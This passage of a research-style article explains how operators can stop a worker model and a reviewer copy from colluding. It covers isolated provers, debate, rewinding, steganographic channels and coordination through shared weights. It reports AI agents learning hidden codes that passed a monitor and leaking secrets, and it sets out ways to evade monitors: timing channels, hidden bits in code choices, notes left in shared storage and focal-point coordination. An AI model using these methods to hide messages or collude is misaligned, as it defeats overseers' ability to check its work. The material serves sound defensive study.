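- If both use the same colouring, at least one of the six lines joins two points of the same colour. The verifier catches them with probability at least 1/2 × 1/6 = 1/12.
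- If their colourings differ on at least one of the four points, the verifier catches them with probability at least 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8.

If the provers choose between plans at random, their chance of being caught is an average of these probabilities, so it is still at least 1/12 per round. The chance that they go uncaught for 50 rounds is at most (11/12)^50, or about 1.3%. This holds even if they confer between rounds, because the next questions are random again.

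*Quantum Coloring Games on Complete Graphs* (Bolduc and Jennings, 2026) solves the game for many other numbers of points and colours, and its formula also gives 1/12 here. Provers that share entangled quantum particles can reduce that figure to 1/18, but ordinary software can't.

### Escaping with a single bit

If the provers can communicate during a round, a single bit is enough for them to pass every time. With the points numbered 1 to 4, prover A answers "red" for points 1 and 3 and "blue" for points 2 and 4. It also sends prover B a 0 if A's point is 1 or 2, and a 1 if it is 3 or 4. The table shows how B then answers.

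| A's point | A's answer | Bit sent | B's answer for point 1 | B's answer for point 2 | B's answer for point 3 | B's answer for point 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | 0 | red | blue | green | green |
| 2 | blue | 0 | red | blue | green | green |
| 3 | red | 1 | green | green | red | blue |
| 4 | blue | 1 | green | green | red | blue |

In every row, B's answer matches A's only when both have the same point, so the verifier never catches them.

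A covert channel could easily carry that bit, for example if A answers early for a 0 and late for a 1. Babai and colleagues prevent this by fixing the time of every message in advance. *Experimental relativistic zero-knowledge proofs* (2020) reports a physical solution, a three-colour test run with the two parties 60 metres apart. Light takes 200 nanoseconds to cover that distance, so answers that arrive sooner can't depend on a message from the other side. This wouldn't work for language models, because they can take seconds to answer and light can circle the Earth seven times in one second. An operator therefore has to close the channels.

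The questions must also be unpredictable. If the verifier always asked about the same lines in the same order, the provers could prepare a new colouring for each round in which the bad line was not the one being asked about.

### Cross-examining a copy in a debate

Researchers have applied this idea to *debate*, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a debate, two models argue for opposing answers, and a judge who couldn't work out the answer alone decides which model wins.

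In 2019, a team at OpenAI tested debate rules with people arguing about physics problems. Dishonest debaters often won by using an ambiguous term and later choosing whichever meaning suited them. For example, a debater might claim that there are five prime numbers up to 10, because there are three between 0 and 5 (2, 3 and 5) and two between 5 and 10 (5 and 7). Each count is correct if "between" includes the endpoints, but then the total counts 5 twice. The debater can answer a challenge to the total by saying that the second range starts after 5, and a challenge to the second count by saying that the range includes 5.

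To fix this, the team let the opponent question a copy of the debater from earlier in the debate. This copy hasn't seen which part of the argument the opponent attacked, so it can't pick the meaning that suits the later argument. If it says the second range includes 5, the opponent attacks the total, and if it says otherwise, the opponent attacks the second count. If copies give different answers, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction. In theory, cross-examination extends what debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, the same gain that a second isolated prover brings.

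People can't be copied, so the team returned to the earlier point in the debate and had the debater commit to an answer. The method looked promising in several examples, but the team didn't report how much it improved judges' accuracy. The team also worried that a dishonest debater might stay too vague to be contradicted.

Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) point out in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that one can run several copies, or query the same model with the earlier messages removed from its context. In their protocol, one debater writes out every step of a long computation and the other points to a step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, so the number of questions that need human judgement doesn't grow with the length of the computation.

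Debate depends on one side being willing and able to expose the other. Two colluding debaters could agree not to point out a certain mistake, and the judge would never look at it. In a multi-prover proof, the verifier is protected even if all the provers plan together to deceive it. This makes the older multi-prover model a better guide for an operator who suspects both the worker and the reviewer.

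### Rewinding a single model

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) looked for ways to check a model's work without relying on a truthful opponent. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) found a more efficient method for some of the same problems. The verifier saves the model's state, asks a question, restores the saved state and asks another. The restored model has no memory of the first question, so it behaves like a second, isolated prover. Guan and colleagues proved that any proof with several isolated provers also works with one prover that the verifier rewinds, with the same probability of error.

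An operator could use this method to check a worker's answers against each other. But the guarantee fails if the model can write to any storage that the operator doesn't also restore. The restored model could read its earlier answers in a single note left in a package store like OpenAI's.

Guan and colleagues tested their method on handwritten digits. A simple classifier guessed the digit from six pixels at a time, and a program reported the majority vote over many such guesses. The verifier looked up only about 76 votes, whether there were 256 or 67 million. For the test images, a false result would typically have required about 30% of the votes to be wrong. The chance that 76 random checks would all miss the wrong votes is about one in a trillion. The program took about 60 times as long to prove its result as to count the votes directly.

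This test measured how much work it took to check an honest program, and did not involve a language model with a reason to lie. Guan and colleagues also note that for a simple majority vote, the verifier could have sampled votes without a prover. The method is useful for computations that do something more complicated with the answers.

### A test with language models

Hammond and Adam-Day (2024), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, tested two provers on a task close to code review. They took Python programs that solved coding problems and had a model insert a subtle bug into half of them, typically by changing about seven characters. GPT-4o acted as the provers and the weaker GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. The provers' goal was to get the verifier to accept every program, correct or not. Hammond and Adam-Day trained both sides over eight rounds.

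Verifiers that could question provers were about 11% more accurate than a verifier trained alone, but one prover helped about as much as two. The second prover made more difference in the hardest cases. Hammond and Adam-Day ran each test program ten times and counted the programs that the verifier got wrong every time. Two provers left the fewest such programs, although debate also did very well on this measure after a change to the training method.

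On a simpler task, deciding whether two networks of points had the same structure, a single prover helped the verifier but two provers did not. Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the verifier found it harder to learn how to question two provers well. These results come from old models and only two tasks, so they are weak evidence of how well the method would work on a capable pair that had planned to deceive.

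### When copies agree on something false

Matching answers from copies of one model are weaker evidence of honesty than matching answers from people. Two human liars tend to improvise different answers to an unexpected question, but two copies with the same cover story may improvise the same one. In the experiment by Ballestero and colleagues, copies often matched on open questions. Questions like those in the colouring test are safer because no set of answers to them is consistent with the false claim.

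Copies can also agree on something false because both believe it. If a worker and a reviewer had both overlooked the flaw in the page-splitting example, questioning them separately would not make them disagree about it. Questioning exposes a shared mistake only if the mistake leads to a contradiction. For example, provers who mistakenly believed they had coloured the four points correctly would fail the colouring test as often as liars.

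Honest copies sometimes disagree too, since language models can answer the same question differently each time. An honest pair that gives mismatched answers to 5% of questions has a 92% chance of at least one mismatch in 50. The operator therefore can't treat a single mismatch as proof of lying, and needs to ask more questions. In 500 rounds of the colouring test, honest provers with this error rate would fail about 25 times. Lying provers with the same error rate would fail about 65 times, so the operator could nearly always tell them apart with a cut-off of around 42 failures.

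Open-ended judgements are harder to test. If an operator asks whether a design is good, two colluders can both say yes, while two honest reviewers may disagree for sensible reasons. Even if the reviewers explain their answers, somebody has to decide whether differently worded explanations mean the same thing.

The operator can sometimes split a judgement into smaller questions with definite answers. Guan and colleagues give the example of a model that reads hundreds of pages of company records and reports which laws the company has broken. A human expert could check a random sample of the smaller judgements behind the report. This works only if errors in a small share of those judgements would not change the conclusion.

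Code review often lacks this property, because one bad line can make a whole program unsafe. If a worker has planted a flaw in one of 10,000 lines, asking about 76 random lines has a 0.76% chance of including the flawed one. The colouring test has the same problem on a large network. If only one of the network's 1,000 lines joins two points of the same colour, the verifier catches the provers about once in 2,000 rounds.

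Babai and colleagues avoid this problem by making the provers answer in terms of polynomials, formulas such as 3x² + 2x + 1. Two different polynomials whose highest power is d agree at no more than d values of x. A lie about one entry therefore changes almost every value the verifier might ask for, and a few random questions are likely to expose it. But this works only for claims that can be translated into exact mathematics. A reviewer's opinion that a change is safe can't be translated this way, so two colluders can confine the lie to the one line that matters.

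## Hidden messages in permitted outputs

However well the operator separates the two instances, the reviewer still has to read the worker's code. The worker chooses the names, the comments and the order of the functions, and many different choices would work equally well. It could therefore use those choices to encode a message, as bidders did with spare digits in the spectrum auctions.

Gustavus Simmons described this situation in 1984 as the *prisoners' problem*. Two prisoners plan an escape in letters that a warden reads, so the letters must look innocent. In 2024, Motwani and colleagues applied the idea to AI agents in an early study of secret collusion.

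### What it means for a message to be hidden

*Tool Use Enables Undetectable Steganography in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Rippin, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) describes a steganographic system as an encoder E and a decoder D. The encoder combines an ordinary output c, a message m and a secret key k into a new output s = E(c, m, k). A reader with the same key recovers the message as m = D(s, k).

The new output must also look ordinary. Let P be the probability distribution of outputs without a hidden message, and Q the distribution with one. Under Christian Cachin's definition, which Ghanem (2026), in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, applies to groups of AI agents, the system is ε-secure if

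Σ P(x) ln [P(x) / Q(x)] ≤ ε

The sum, called the *relative entropy*, runs over all possible outputs x. It is zero if the two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

The number ε limits how well any monitor that sees only the outputs can detect hidden messages. A monitor flags some set of outputs, and by a standard inequality, the probability of any set differs between P and Q by at most √(ε/2). A monitor that raises a false alarm on a share α of innocent outputs therefore detects at most α + √(ε/2) of the outputs with hidden messages.

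For example, suppose that half of all honest reports contain the word "however", that 55% of reports with hidden messages do, and that nothing else differs. The relative entropy is

0.5 ln(0.5/0.55) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.45) ≈ 0.005

and √(0.005/2) is 0.05. A monitor with a 1% false alarm rate therefore catches at most 6% of the hidden messages. Reading more helps, because relative entropy adds up over independent reports. Over 100 reports it reaches 0.5, and the limit rises to α + 0.5.

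If ε is zero, the limit is α. The monitor then flags hidden messages exactly as often as innocent outputs, no matter how many it reads or how capable it is. In practice, a slightly weaker standard is enough. The distributions may differ as long as no test that runs in a reasonable time can tell them apart without the key. In a few trials by Rippin and colleagues, agents with ordinary coding tools used published research to build working systems that met this standard.

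The operator also has to know P. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* that this is circular for language models, because to collect examples of innocent text, the operator must already know which texts are innocent.

### How much fits

Language models write in *tokens*, which are words or parts of words. Capacity is usually measured in hidden bits per token, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography* (2026). At 0.1 bits per token, a 500-token report carries 50 hidden bits. This rate is a modest assumption. *Addressing Tokenization Inconsistency in Steganography and Watermarking Based on Large Language Models* (2025) tested methods at 2 to 6 bits per token, which would give 1,000 to 3,000 hidden bits in the same report.

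A form can carry much less. A field with v permitted values carries at most log₂ v bits, so three fields with four values each carry at most 3 × 2 = 6 bits. An accept-or-reject verdict carries at most 1 bit.

How much these amounts matter depends on what the colluders need to communicate. Identifying one line in a 10,000-line program takes 14 bits (log₂ 10,000 ≈ 13.3, rounded up).

| Output | Hidden bits | Outputs needed to point to one line in 10,000 |
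|---|---|---|
| 500-token report, at 0.1 bits per token | 50 | 1 |
| Three fields with four values each | 6 | 3 |
| Accept or reject | 1 | 14 |

One-bit verdicts can add up to a longer message only if the agent reading them has a record of earlier ones. If the operator wipes that agent's memory after every verdict, it can't collect more than one bit unless it can look up earlier verdicts in a log. With such a log, 1,000 verdicts could carry 1,000 bits, enough for 125 characters of plain text.

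Even a hidden channel that can't be closed completely can be made slow enough to usefully delay the theft of a large secret. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, considered an attacker who controls a company's server and hides stolen model weights in the model's answers. Their defence reruns the model with the same random numbers and checks that it produces the same tokens. This cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5%. They estimated that stealing a one-terabyte model would then take more than 200 days instead of about one. But the method doesn't help when the model itself hides a message in its answers, because the rerun would produce the same tokens.

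Colluders may also need to send very little information to cause harm. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* argues that limiting leaked information does not automatically limit the harm, since a capable sender will use its few bits to convey the most damaging fact. A single bit can reveal whether a person has a particular diagnosis, or whether a change contains a deliberate flaw. A capacity limit does protect against harm if the sender isn't strategic, if the two parties can't both work out which fact to communicate, or if even the most damaging fact is too large for the channel.

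### Agreeing on a code

The agent reading the message also has to know how to decode it. Isolation stops the worker and the reviewer from agreeing on a method and key beforehand, and wiping their memories removes any earlier agreement. They may still arrive at the same method because they share weights. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* adds that the agents don't always need a secret key if the output is random enough.

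Rippin and colleagues measured how often separate instances would choose the same scheme. They asked several Anthropic models to plan a way of communicating with an unseen partner, with 100 plans per model in each of eight settings. If m of n plans choose a given option, the probability that two plans drawn at random agree is

Σ m(m − 1) / [n(n − 1)]

where the sum runs over the options. With 60 plans for one option and 40 for another, this is (60 × 59 + 40 × 39) / (100 × 99) ≈ 0.52.

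The plans often agreed on a broad family of schemes, but the measured rate of complete agreement was zero in every setting that required an undetectable scheme. Complete agreement is hard because every detail has to match. If two instances had a 50% chance of agreeing on the family and on each of five further details, they would agree on everything 1.6% of the time (0.5⁶).

Rippin and colleagues call the zero-match results inconclusive. A hundred plans make 4,950 pairs, so a match rate of one in 10,000 would produce only about half a match on average. The planning instances also had no tools, whereas a web search or a shared file could lead two agents to the same published scheme.

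### Learning a code by trial and error

Instances that meet repeatedly can settle on a code over several attempts. In *Despite Instructions* (Dineen, Ren and colleagues, 2026), a sender saw one of four values, which it was supposed to keep secret. It then chose one of four approved sentences that all summarised the same public report. The receiver guessed the value, and both learned only whether the guess was right. After 24 rounds, pairs of GPT-5.6 Sol agents recovered the value 95% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Six of the nine pairings of models did better than chance.

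In a second task, the senders wrote their own messages for 60 rounds, and a monitor screened each one. The monitor approved every final message from the Sol senders, and the receivers still recovered 98.8% of the secrets.

These percentages can be converted into bits. If a receiver is right with probability r, and its errors, e = 1 − r, fall evenly on the three wrong values, each message carries

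2 + r log₂ r + e log₂(e/3) bits

| Sol agents | Secrets recovered | Bits per message |
|---|---|---|
| Approved sentences | 95% | 1.6 |
| Free text | 98.8% | 1.9 |
| Free text, receiver's history removed | 26% | about 0 |
| Free text, paraphrased only after learning | 45% | 0.14 |
| Free text, paraphrased from the start | 75–87.5% | 0.8–1.3 |

The third row supports wiping memory, since a receiver without a history learned almost nothing from the same messages. But shortening memory is not enough, because receivers that kept only the latest eight rounds still recovered 95.6% of the secrets.

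Withholding feedback also helps if the operator does it early. When Dineen and colleagues continued the games with approved sentences from round eight, pairs that still received feedback finished about 29 percentage points higher than pairs that didn't. A code reviewer may get equivalent feedback if its score depends on whether it lets the worker's chosen flaw through.

For one set of messages, Sol instances questioned separately already favoured the same way of matching messages to values, and a new receiver needed no practice to decode messages from a sender that used it. Shared expectations helped much less with other sets.

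The ability varied widely by model. GPT-5.6 Terra senders did nearly as well as Sol, but receivers of Luna's messages performed near chance. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in three of ten games, and the monitor rejected nearly all of Claude Sonnet 5's final messages. Because the reward in these games depended on the secret, the results show what agents can learn under pressure to leak, but not how often they would try in ordinary work.

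### Fixed formats

The four approved sentences were a fixed format but still carried 1.6 of a possible 2 bits, because they all meant the same thing and the sender could choose among them freely. An operator can avoid this by allowing only one entry for each meaning. The reviewer then has to enter something false to send an arbitrary message, and the operator can look for false entries by rechecking a sample of the reviews.

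Standard order and spacing suit tools as well as verdict forms. Ghanem notes that an interface that accepts only structured input leaves less room for hidden messages.

A reviewer limited to true entries may still be able to hide a message in its choice of entries. If it finds five bugs but may report only three, it has ten possible selections, which can carry up to 3.3 bits. Requiring it to report all five in a standard order removes that choice, though it can still pretend to have missed one.

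A fixed format leaves out explanation. A reviewer with three fields can't describe an unfamiliar flaw or say why a repair would fail. The worker's output is even harder to restrict, because nobody can reduce a program to a short form.

### Paraphrasing and summaries

Another model can paraphrase a message, changing its wording but keeping its meaning. Early results were encouraging. Roger and Greenblatt (2023), in *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning*, found that under the right conditions paraphrasing left at most 3 hidden bits per kilobyte of text. A 500-token report is about two kilobytes, so it would carry at most about 6 bits. In most of the tests, the paraphraser was a weaker model than the sender, which was assumed to make it unable to read and preserve a hidden message. By the same reasoning, a copy of the sender would be a poor choice of paraphraser.

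Hidden messages can survive rewriting if they depend on the content of a model's reasoning rather than its wording. *Conceptual Steganography* (Zhou and May, 2026) tested such messages. After an ordinary rewrite, a reader recovered 30–99% of them exactly, depending on the model and task. Accuracy stayed within about 1%. A rewrite that targeted the content carrying the message cut recovery on science questions from 89–99% to 20–41%, but an operator seldom knows what to target.

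The effect of paraphrasing also depends on when it starts. In the games by Dineen and colleagues, paraphrasing an established channel cut the information per message from about 1.9 bits to 0.14, which could still in principle add up to nearly 14 bits over 100 messages. When the paraphraser worked from the first round, all three pairs tested learned to communicate through it. The rewriting also damaged useful content. Only 28 of 160 rewrites preserved the facts of an original that the public report supported.

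Code is easier to rewrite safely than prose in one respect, because the operator can run tests to check that it still works. A program can standardise the layout, delete the comments and rename the variables. But these changes leave the choice of method and any deliberate flaw in place, and such a flaw may be odd enough to attract an accomplice's attention.

A summary leaves less room for a hidden message, since 50 tokens at 0.1 bits each carry only 5 bits, but it can still convey information it doesn't state. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and then decide from the summary alone. Nationality determined the outcomes in the training data, but the model lost reward for mentioning it. The summaries instead conveyed nationality through a positive or negative tone. The model's decisions matched the biased outcomes about 90% of the time, compared with 70% for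 a rule based on income and expenses.

A summary by a separate model would remove more of the sender's wording, but it could repeat the tone. The summary would also leave out detail, so it would be of little use to a reviewer looking for one bad line of code.

### Statistical detection across many agents

*Steganalysis* means looking for statistical signs of hidden messages without decoding them. It leaves the messages untouched, so no useful content is lost. Ghanem's August 2026 design is for groups of agents that belong to different organisations, where no monitor can inspect every model. It combines several signs:

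- whether an agent's outputs predict a result, such as who wins an auction, across repeated runs;
- whether the pattern disappears when the agents' identities are shuffled;
- unusual word frequencies, timing or use of tools.

The alarm threshold comes from runs known to be innocent. Ghanem has published no measured detection rates for the design, so its effectiveness is still unknown.

Suppose 100 of 10,000 reports carry hidden messages, each with a relative entropy of 0.005. The earlier formula implies that a monitor that judges reports one at a time, with a 1% false alarm rate, would find at most 6 of the 100 and raise 99 false alarms.

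Combining reports makes detection easier, but colluders can spread a message over many sessions, and Ghanem describes this as an open problem. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up across sessions. An operator can at least keep linked records of all sessions for the monitor while wiping the agents' memories. Agents that collude through openly true statements may leave no such statistical signs.

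### Watching what the reader does

The limit on detection applies only to monitors that see nothing but the outputs. A developer can also inspect its own model's internal activity. *Now You (Still) See Me* (2026) trained five open models to hide messages. In its first experiment, with thresholds set for 5% false alarms, at least one of two kinds of detector caught every model.

Anwar and colleagues look at behaviour instead. They give the same message to the suspected reader and to a trusted model of similar ability that doesn't know the code, and measure how much the message helps each one with a task:

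gap = reader's improvement − trusted model's improvement

In one test, a message in code words raised the reader's accuracy by 52 percentage points and the trusted model's by only about 4. The method can expose even a perfectly hidden message, because it depends on what the reader does with the message. The operator must be able to replay the message, test the responses safely and see the effect soon, so the method would miss a message that matters only months later.

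For code review, the operator could give the same change to the regular reviewer, a fresh copy and a different model. If only the regular reviewer approves a flawed change, it may have learned a code from earlier work. A fresh copy can't expose a code that comes from the weights, because both copies have the same weights. Even a related model may be a poor comparison. When Anwar and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4.1 to write in cipher, trusted models based on GPT-4.1 showed a smaller gap than those based on GPT-5, perhaps because they could partly read the cipher.

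## Coordination through shared weights, without messages

Two copies of a model may be able to collude even if the operator has closed every channel between them, including hidden ones. Each copy must decide on its own whether to side with the other, and both must then choose the same plan. Shared weights help with both decisions, because each copy can often predict the other's choice by considering what it would do in the other's place.

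A reviewer that is a copy of the worker may be willing to help but guess wrongly which flaw the worker wants approved, or it may guess correctly and report the flaw anyway.

### The prisoner's dilemma against a copy

If both instances want only to get the flaw through, neither has a reason to report the other. The decision is harder when each wants points for itself, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma. There, each gets 3 points if both collude and 1 if both report. If only one reports, it gets 5 and the other gets 0.

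In *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979), the philosopher David Lewis considered two prisoners who think alike. In Newcomb's problem, a person can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open one containing $1,000. Beforehand, a very reliable predictor put $1 million in the closed box only if it expected the person to leave the open one. Lewis argued that a replica in the next cell plays the same role as the predictor, because a prisoner's choice is good evidence of what the replica chooses but has no effect on it.

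Let p be the probability that a copy makes the same choice as the agent, whichever choice that is. An agent that treats its own choice as evidence expects

3p + 0(1 − p) = 3p points from cooperating with its copy, and

1p + 5(1 − p) = 5 − 4p points from betraying it.

If copies make the same choice with probability p, cooperating (here, colluding) has a higher expected payoff than betraying when 3p > 5 − 4p, or p > 5/7 (about 71%). If they match 90% of the time, cooperating is worth 2.7 points on average and betraying 1.4. Philosophers call this way of reasoning *evidential decision theory*.

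Douglas Hofstadter reached a similar conclusion, which he called *superrationality*. Players who know they are all equally rational should expect to reach the same answer, so they should choose the answer that is best if everyone gives it. In 1983, Hofstadter tried this on 20 friends, with the same four payoffs in dollars. Each friend made one choice, which applied to their games with all 19 others. Fourteen betrayed and earned $43 each, and six cooperated and earned $15 each. If all 20 had cooperated, each would have earned $57. But the friends had much less reason to expect to think alike than two copies of a model do.

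*Causal decision theorists*, including Lewis, reply that an agent should count only what its choice causes. If the copy cooperates with probability c, which the agent can't change, betraying is worth 5c + 1(1 − c) = 1 + 4c and cooperating is worth 3c. Betraying is therefore always better, by 1 + c points. The copies' choices match because they share weights, and neither agent changes those weights by choosing.

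Evidential reasoners answer that two copies who reason their way get 3 points each, while two causal reasoners get 1 each. Causal reasoners reply that the first pair had cooperative partners, and either could have earned 5 by betraying the other. *Functional decision theory*, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, treats two exact copies as one calculation carried out twice. On this view, an agent decides the calculation's result for both copies, so it should cooperate. Philosophers still disagree about which theory is right, but an operator only needs to know which one its agents follow.

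A high match rate doesn't by itself give evidential reasoners a reason to cooperate. Suppose each copy betrays 90% of the time, at random and independently of the other. They make the same choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), which is above the 71% threshold. But neither copy's choice is evidence about the other's, so each expects 0.3 points from cooperating and 1.4 from betraying. The formula only applies if the probability of a match, p, is the same whether the agent cooperates or betrays.

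This affects how an operator should reward agents for reporting each other. If an agent that reports alone gets T points instead of 5, an evidential reasoner will report only if T > 2p/(1 − p), where p is the probability that copies make the same choice. T must therefore exceed 18 points if p is 90% and 198 if p is 99%. Raising the reward for when both report takes fewer points. If each agent then gets more than 3, reporting is better at every value of p.

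### Programs that read each other's code

Agents that could inspect each other wouldn't have to estimate p. In *Program Equilibrium*, Moshe Tennenholtz (2004) studied a game in which each player submits a program to play the prisoner's dilemma, and each program can read the other's code. One such program cooperates if the other's code is identical to its own and betrays otherwise. If both players submit it, each gets 3 points. If one player submits anything else, the program betrays that player, who gets at most 1. Neither player gains by switching, so cooperation is stable even when the game is played only once and betrayal can't be punished later. However, if the two programs differ by even a single space, both betray.

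Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, avoided this weakness with programs that search for proofs. Their *FairBot* cooperates if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise betrays. Two FairBots might seem to be stuck, each waiting for the other. They cooperate because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic. It says that if a formal system can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", it can also prove S. Let S be the statement that both FairBots cooperate:

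1. Suppose that a proof of S exists.
2. Each FairBot finds the proof, which shows that the other will cooperate.
3. Each FairBot therefore cooperates, so S is true.

The formal system can carry out these steps itself, so it proves that if S is provable, S is true. By Löb's theorem it then proves S, and both programs find the proof and cooperate. The two programs can be written quite differently. FairBot also never cooperates with a program that betrays it, as long as the formal system proves only true statements.

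Language model agents normally can't read their own weights, and nobody knows how to prove what billions of weights will do with a given prompt. But the agents can estimate how similarly another agent will reason.

### Telling a model that its partner is similar

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) had nine models play a single-round prisoner's dilemma. They told each model how similar the other player was, on a scale from 0% to 100%, and sampled ten decisions at each level. When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except the older GPT-4o defected almost every time. At 100% similarity, six of the nine always cooperated, having reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%.

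The others behaved differently. GPT-5.4 mini betrayed at every similarity level, and in its written reasoning it tended to treat the other player as a separate decision-maker that it couldn't influence, as a causal decision theorist would. Claude Haiku 4.5's cooperation peaked at 70% of its decisions at 80% similarity, and it never cooperated at higher levels. GPT-4o sometimes cooperated and sometimes betrayed at every level.

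The models that cooperated mostly did so out of self-interest. As similarity rose, superrational arguments appeared in up to 96% of their reasoning, while concern for the players' joint welfare rarely appeared. The models usually assumed that a player who didn't match their choice would betray. If p is the probability of a match, then with the payoffs used here, that assumption makes cooperating worth 3p and betraying worth 1, so the threshold for cooperating falls from p = 5/7 to p = 1/3.

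Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated even when they learned that the similarity score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Models that read another model's answers and reasoning rated it as very similar to themselves, even on difficult exam questions where the two often gave different answers. Using a reviewer from another developer may therefore not prevent this kind of cooperation, especially if the agents can read each other's reasoning. Similarity produced much less cooperation in a game with more than two players.

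Cooperating broke no rule in these games, but Tan and colleagues tested a similar message in their wiki quiz, where the rules forbade sharing answers. They told some groups of Gemma copies that the other participants were instances of the same agent, and other groups that they were copies with the same weights and instructions. The second wording raised the collusion rate by 18 percentage points in groups of four and 11 in groups of eight, but made little difference in groups of 16 or more.

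The wording affected whether the copies shared answers, but not where they put them. With either version, more than 90% of first-round notes were on pages with the same title. The effect was also smaller when Gemma was told that more copies were taking part. In groups of four, mentioning shared weights made copies that received their first answer in the second round 21 percentage points more likely to post it. When Tan and colleagues told these groups that there were 64 copies, the increase was only about 5 points.

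An operator can avoid this encouragement by not telling the worker or the reviewer which model the other runs on, since neither needs to know. The reviewer may still recognise the worker's style, and stronger models may need less encouragement. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models had more favourable attitudes to evidential decision theory.

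### Settling on the same plan

Agents may fail to follow a plan they all know is best because they don't trust each other to follow it. In a *stag hunt*, players do best if they all hunt a stag, but a player who hunts it alone does worse than one who settles for smaller prey. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), agents from four model families never cooperated in this game when they couldn't communicate. Agents from a single family cooperated 52% of the time without communicating, and always cooperated when they could send each other a single word. Blocking messages therefore still helps limit collusion between similar agents.

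When no plan is obviously best, agents need a focal point, an option each expects the other to choose. Ballestero and colleagues asked copies of the same model open questions. The copies gave the same answer 72% of the time when they were trying to match and 58% of the time when they had no reason to, so most of their success required no reasoning about the partner. On some questions, though, trying to match changed the answer. When asked for any positive number, models chose the number 1 about 6% of the time, but they chose it 79% of the time when they had to match another model.

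Telling the models that they were playing against an identical copy raised the match rate by less than two percentage points. In the experiments by Kundu and colleagues and by Tan and colleagues, similar information made some models much more willing to cooperate. Such information seems to help much less with finding a common plan, perhaps because copies already tend to choose the same options.

Copies were worse than people at choosing different answers. When Ballestero and colleagues rewarded players for not matching, copies still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for people. Copies of Gemma 3 27B matched 93% of the time. This makes some forms of collusion harder, such as two workers each planting a different half of a flaw. It also makes honest review less thorough, because two copies that choose which files to check may choose the same ones, so the operator should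 assign the files. Copies did better when they first listed up to 100 answers and then picked one at random, matching only 12% of the time.

People did better than language models on questions that depended on culture. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) used 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. When the aim was to match each other's answers, a group of seven open models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. People used cultural associations that the models missed, while the models favoured options that were central in some way. The models caught up when told to choose the option most culturally relevant to people. Models from one family matched each other more often than the mixed group did.

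More reasoning didn't improve coordination, and sometimes made it worse. GPT-oss-120B often wrote a long argument and then picked the first option on the list. Aharon and colleagues had put the options in random order, so the first option varied between runs. An operator could likewise shuffle the options separately for each instance. That would disrupt copies that coordinate by position, but not those that choose an option for its content.

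### When copies misjudge each other

Copies can also be too confident that they share a convention. In the guessing game by Hayler and colleagues, where one player can use a light to signal whether it sees a cat or a dog, the pair gains 10 points for a correct guess and loses 10 for a wrong one. Paying 5 points to show the animal instead guarantees a net gain of 5. If the second player reads the light correctly with probability r, the free signal is worth

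10r − 10(1 − r) = 20r − 10

This is more than 5 only if r is above 75%.

GPT-5.2 originally paid to show the animal about three quarters of the time. When its instructions said that the other player was an identical instance, it paid only about 5% of the time. Otherwise it switched the light on whichever animal it saw, so even a perfect copy could learn nothing from the light. Gemini 3 Pro consistently used "on" for a cat and could coordinate with itself. An instance can predict what its copy will do by considering what it would do itself, but only if the model behaves consistently.

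Small changes in the description also affected the models' choices. Hayler and colleagues used a red light and a blue light as the signals in a second version of the game, and translated the whole description into German in a third. Some models changed how often they paid to show the animal, even though the payoffs stayed the same. When models wrote programs to play the game, many chose their signals by alphabetical order, which can change with the language. "Cat" comes before "dog", but in German "Katze" comes after "Hund". This supports the idea of giving copies of one model different instructions to make coordination harder.

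Some copies failed to coordinate when two options stood out for different reasons. In one game, players had to choose the same lever. One lever paid slightly more, and a big red arrow pointed to another. Claude Opus 4.5's programs chose the lever with the arrow in all six runs, while Gemini 3 Pro's reliably chose the one that paid more. Most other models switched between the two levers from run to run, so two programs from the same model often failed to match.

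Newer models have overcome many of these failures. In *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026) gave models coding tools and asked them to write programs that could cooperate with partners they had never met. The agents could test a program only with copies of itself. Each model did this in six separate runs, and the researchers then paired programs from different runs. The table shows average scores in one layout of a cooperative cooking game, where players must form a convention as they play. The first row shows an earlier method, in which programs learned by playing with copies of themselves.

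| Programs produced by | Score with partner from the same run | Score with partner from a different run |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier self-play training | 194 | −30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 214 | 202 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 209 | 120 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 214 | 177 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 231 | 218 |

Programs written by different models also worked together. But these agents had been told to coordinate, could revise their programs many times, and wrote programs that could observe their partners during the game. A worker and a reviewer that run one after another have fewer opportunities to coordinate, since the worker never sees how the reviewer responds. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* cites early evidence that coordination on compatible schemes depends on shared artefacts, repeated interaction and common knowledge. An operator can limit shared artefacts and repeated interaction, but not the knowledge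 that every copy has in its weights.

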